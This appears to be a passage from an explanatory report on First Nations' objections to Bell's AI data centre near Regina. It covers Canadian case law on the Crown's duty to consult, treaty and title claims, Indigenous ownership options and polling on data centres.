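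Carry the Kettle First Nation wants construction to stop until an environmental assessment is complete and governments have consulted and accommodated the nation under its treaty, according to paNOW's *Carry the Kettle First Nation call on provincial and federal governments* (2026). Accommodating the nation would mean changing the project or offering something in return for its harm. Chief Cliff Thomson is mainly worried about water. People on and around the reserve raise cattle, the area is prone to drought, and the nation wants to protect the aquifer beneath its land.

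Bell's sealed cooling system addresses part of that worry, but the gas plant's water use is unknown. The nation's complaint about process is harder to answer. If Bell and the premier left a registered letter unanswered for almost five months, they missed an easy chance to explain the project before it quadrupled.

The nation also says that on September 3 the federal government exempted gas-fired power plants from impact assessment. If that exemption covers Bell's plant, there will be no federal review. The provincial assessment would then be much more important for studying the plant and consulting First Nations about it.

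### Standing Buffalo asks for the documents

Standing Buffalo, about 75 kilometers northeast of Regina, has done more to prepare for a legal dispute. Chief Rodger Redman wrote to Bibic on October 2 to ask for technical documents, giving Bell ten business days, until October 19, to answer. The nation said it was prepared to go to court and that the campus stood on unceded Dakota territory, land its people never gave up by treaty (Blake, 2026, *First Nation Says Bell AI Data Centre in Saskatchewan*).

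The letter raised groundwater monitoring, cooling, power generation, equipment disposal and eventual site restoration. *Sask. First Nation demands consultation on AI data centre near Regina* (Hayter, 2026) reported that Redman also said the expansion would use a third of the province's natural gas and asked how that would affect people's gas bills. He may have meant electricity, since the full campus would draw power equal to nearly a third of the province's record load.

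Dan Rink, who runs AI infrastructure at Bell AI Fabric, replied on October 16. He gave publicly available information on cooling, water, power, recycling and decommissioning, and offered to meet the chief and council. He would not share the technical reports, commercial agreements and letters to regulators, writing that Bell does not release such documents "outside the regulatory processes they were prepared for" (Blake, 2026, *Bell Won't Share AI Data Centre Documents With Sask. First Nation*).

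By October 20, Standing Buffalo had concluded that important technical information was missing. Redman said the nation's elders and technical experts were ready to assess the project under its own published review process, Bamhour reported. The nation gave Bell until 5 p.m. on November 16 to say whether it would share the information and take part. It said any meeting with Bell would be only for sharing information and would not replace consultation by governments or signal consent. It is unclear whether Bell changed its answer by the deadline.

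Bell could release its groundwater and noise studies while keeping its leases and supply contracts confidential. It has good reason to keep the leases and contracts private, because they contain prices its competitors would like to see, but less reason to withhold the studies. An environmental assessment of the expansion would probably make similar studies public anyway, and Rink said that being a good neighbor meant answering questions openly.

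### When governments have to consult

Canada's federal and provincial governments, known in law as the Crown, must consult Indigenous peoples before making decisions that could harm their rights. Courts base this duty on section 35 of the *Constitution Act, 1982*, which protects Aboriginal and treaty rights, and on the principle that the Crown must deal honorably with Indigenous peoples.

The leading case on the duty to consult is *Haida Nation v. British Columbia* (2004). British Columbia had let the company Weyerhaeuser take over a logging license on Haida Gwaii without consulting the Haida, who claimed the islands but had not yet proved their title in court. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the province should have consulted anyway, since the Haida might otherwise win their case after loggers had cut down the forest. Weyerhaeuser had no such duty, because it comes from the Crown's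 history of claiming Indigenous land and making treaties. A government can ask a company to hold meetings and share studies, but the government remains responsible for the result.

Bell's refusal to share documents therefore doesn't breach the duty. Standing Buffalo is also right that a meeting with Bell would not replace talks with the government, unless the government had delegated part of its consultation to Bell.

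In *Rio Tinto Alcan v. Carrier Sekani Tribal Council* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the duty to consult arises when the government knows, or ought to know, about a right or a credible claim to one, and is itself considering an action that could cause new harm to that right. The case concerned the Crown corporation BC Hydro's purchase of electricity from a dam built in the 1950s. The court treated the purchase as government action but found that it would not change the river, so British Columbia did not have to consult about it.

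That ruling could matter for SaskPower, which is also a Crown corporation. Its decision to supply the first phase was government action, but a First Nation would have to show that the decision could cause new harm to its rights. It might argue that the decision would keep coal units running for longer.

### How the duty applies to Bell's land

Bell owns the site of the first phase and is buying farmland for the expansion. Private ownership removes the most common trigger for the duty to consult, a government decision to lease or license public land. It also limits treaty rights on the site. In *R. v. Badger* (1996), the Supreme Court held that treaty hunters could use private land only if it had no visible use incompatible with hunting. Farmed fields beside a city would rarely qualify. A First Nation would have a better case about effects outside the site, on groundwater, air or wildlife.

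Sherwood probably had no duty of its own to consult First Nations when it rezoned the land. In *Neskonlith Indian Band v. Salmon Arm* (2012), a First Nation challenged a city's permit for a shopping center on private land beside its reserve. British Columbia's Court of Appeal held that the city had no duty to consult the First Nation, partly because municipalities lack the resources and powers to consult properly. That decision does not bind Saskatchewan's courts, and a First Nation could argue that Sherwood was a special case because the province had appointed most of its council.

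The province's approval of the expansion strengthens the case for consultation, though perhaps not by much yet. Under *Rio Tinto*, high-level planning decisions can trigger the duty to consult, and the province has endorsed both the size of the expansion and its use of gas. But in *Buffalo River Dene Nation v. Saskatchewan* (2015), the province's Court of Appeal found no duty to consult at the stage when Saskatchewan issued oil sands exploration permits. The permits gave the company no access to the surface, and it would need further approvals before it could disturb the land. The province can argue that its approval of Bell's expansion is similar because it doesn't allow Bell to build anything.

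Later decisions would be easier to challenge.

| Decision on the expansion | Who makes it | Would it trigger the duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum and approval under the Data Centre Framework | Province | Arguable, because neither authorizes construction |
| Rezoning | Sherwood | Probably not, though any provincial approval of it might |
| Environmental approval | Provincial environment minister | Yes, if the project could harm rights |
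| Consent for a private power plant | SaskPower | Probably, if the plant could harm rights |
| Pipeline to the power plant | SaskEnergy or TransGas, and provincial regulators | Likely if the route crosses public land where people hunt |
| Signing leases and building halls | Bell | No |

The power plant is the expansion's weakest point, both legally and practically. Nobody outside the project knows where it will be, and a plant or pipeline near public land could affect hunting, unlike data halls on a plowed field.

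A nation that won in court could delay the project but not veto it. Judges usually cancel or suspend the approval and send the government back to consult. The Federal Court of Appeal cancelled the approval of the Trans Mountain oil pipeline expansion in August 2018, and the federal cabinet approved the project again ten months later. A similar delay could hurt Bell if it had already promised a tenant an opening date or reserved turbines. A court would be reluctant to halt the first phase if the building were nearly finished and governments had made their decisions months earlier, though it could still declare that they should have consulted.

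### What the treaties say

Carry the Kettle and Standing Buffalo would bring different kinds of claims to court. The Regina area is in the territory of Treaty 4, which Cree and Saulteaux leaders made with the Crown in 1874 and Carry the Kettle's ancestors joined in 1877. Under the treaty's written terms, the nations surrendered their land in return for reserves, payments and the right to keep hunting and fishing on land the government had not put to other uses. Many First Nations dispute that their leaders agreed to give up the land. Even if they did, Carry the Kettle has treaty rights that the province must consider. In *Mikisew Cree First Nation v. Canada* (2005), the Supreme Court confirmed that the duty to consult applies when governments put treaty land to other uses.

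Standing Buffalo did not sign Treaty 4, and the Dakota signed none of the numbered treaties that cover the Prairies. Canada gave them reserves but long regarded them as refugees from the United States, because many had come north after an 1862 war in Minnesota. The Dakota say their territory already extended into what is now Canada. In comments to CBC News that Blake relayed, elder Wayne Goodwill said the Dakota lived on the land long before the treaties. In July 2024, the federal government apologized to nine Dakota and Lakota nations for treating them as outsiders and recognized them as Aboriginal peoples of Canada.

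That recognition helps Standing Buffalo, but it does not prove title to the land near Regina. Under *Tsilhqot'in Nation v. British Columbia* (2014), a nation must show that it occupied the land sufficiently and exclusively when the Crown claimed sovereignty. Exclusive occupation could be hard to prove on plains that the Cree, Saulteaux, Nakoda and Métis also used. Courts have also disagreed about Aboriginal title to private land. A British Columbia judge found in 2025 that it could exist on privately owned land, but later that year New Brunswick's Court of Appeal ruled against declaring it over private owners' land.

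Standing Buffalo doesn't need to win title to be owed consultation, because the duty can arise before a nation proves its rights, as Benjamin Ralston, who teaches Aboriginal law at the University of Saskatchewan, pointed out. Under *Haida*, how much a government must do depends on how strong the claim is and how serious the harm could be. A weak claim may require only notice and a chance to comment, while a strong one can require changes to the project. Goodwill said hunting and gathering were getting harder each year as development spread. A claim based on those activities, with evidence of where the project would affect them, might be easier to prove than title.

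Saskatchewan has resisted consulting over claims to Aboriginal title, which its 2010 consultation policy excluded. Métis Nation–Saskatchewan has challenged that position in court, and in February 2025 the Supreme Court allowed one of the challenges, over uranium exploration permits, to go ahead. A ruling against the province in that dispute would also help Standing Buffalo.

Standing Buffalo has fought a similar case before, challenging federal approvals of three oil pipelines. It lost in 2009, when the Federal Court of Appeal held that the energy regulator did not have to decide whether the government had consulted First Nations properly. In two 2017 decisions, *Clyde River* and *Chippewas of the Thames*, the Supreme Court held that a regulator's approval can trigger the government's duty to consult. First Nations therefore have a better chance of challenging approvals of private projects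 now than Standing Buffalo had in 2009.

### George Gordon First Nation and the case for ownership

George Gordon First Nation supports the project. It signed a memorandum of understanding with Bell before the March announcement, and Chief Shawn Longman said he saw a chance for members to get jobs at the site. According to Wealth Professional, Don Ross, who heads the nation's development company, said it should be able to compete for the full $12 billion opportunity. Most of that money will go to chip and server makers abroad, so the amount open to a local contractor is much closer to Bell's $1.7 billion.

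The nation is also a neighbor, having bought land across the road from the site in 2019. Janna Pratt, a member who lives in Regina, said the land was meant to become reserve land for the whole community. *New AI Data Centre sparks concerns* (Raine, 2026) reports that she fears the data center will limit the land's use and expects only one or two members to get permanent jobs. Pratt also said she was refused a chance to speak at a Sherwood community meeting. Neither her criticism nor the chief's support shows what most members think of the project. Ralston noted that an agreement with one First Nation doesn't automatically satisfy governments' obligations to others.

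Neither Bell nor the nation has announced an ownership stake. Beveridge has called for the province to require Indigenous ownership, which already exists elsewhere in the energy industry. Twenty-three First Nations and Métis communities bought nearly 12 percent of seven Enbridge pipelines in Alberta for $1.12 billion in 2022. Owners receive income for as long as an asset earns money, and they usually get financial and technical information about it.

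Under BCE's projections, a one-tenth stake in Bell's share of the first phase would cost $170 million if Bell sold it at cost, and would earn about $40 million a year before interest and taxes. Repaying a ten-year loan for the full price at 5 percent interest would take about $22 million a year, leaving $18 million. That would probably be worth more to a First Nation than a few jobs. But Bell would have little reason to sell at cost once the halls were leased, and at twice the price the loan payments would exceed the income.

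The expansion's power plant might suit Indigenous investors better, because it could run for decades and Bell is still looking for money to build it. The federal government has a $10 billion program to guarantee loans for this kind of investment. The investors would need protection in case the data center's tenants left.

### How broad is local support?

On November 5, the day Sherwood voted on the expansion, Bibic told analysts that people in and around Regina and Sherwood were "very supportive". He acknowledged opposition in "some segments" and said BCE was trying to address their concerns, BNN Bloomberg reported. *Bell's data centre in Saskatchewan faces opposition* (Hudes, 2026) described the company as working to smooth over tensions.

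Bibic's best evidence of support comes from institutions and businesses. Sherwood's council has approved everything Bell has asked for, George Gordon's leaders are partners, and hundreds of local people have worked on the site. Regina's mayor welcomed the first phase. But Bibic offered no survey of residents, and the city council's 5–4 vote suggests that opinion in Regina is more divided than he said.

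Polling on data centers in general is less favorable. In an Angus Reid Institute survey of more than 4,000 Canadians, 70 percent of respondents in Saskatchewan wanted their province to limit large data centers, compared with 64 percent nationally (Cairns, 2026, *Poll finds 70% in Saskatchewan want limits on large data centre development*). Only 18 percent of Canadians wanted their province to encourage more. If the institute sampled each province in proportion to its population, only about 120 people in Saskatchewan took part, and the margin of error would be about eight points. The gap between Saskatchewan and the national figure could then be due to chance, but a majority in the province would still clearly favor limits.

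Canadians who want limits on data centers don't necessarily oppose Bell's project. About half of those who wanted limits cited water use, which Bell's cooling design largely avoids, while 38 percent cited electricity costs. Some might accept this data center if they believed Bell's assurances. In an earlier Leger poll, 81 percent of respondents worried about higher power bills, but more favored than opposed building data centers for Canadian-based AI services (Karadeglija, 2026, *Fears are widespread about data centre impacts on Canada’s water, environment*). Bell's first phase only partly fits that description because it has two American tenants.

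Neither poll measured opinion in Regina or Sherwood, so Bibic could still be right about the immediate area. Bell could check by paying for an independent survey there and publishing the questions and results.
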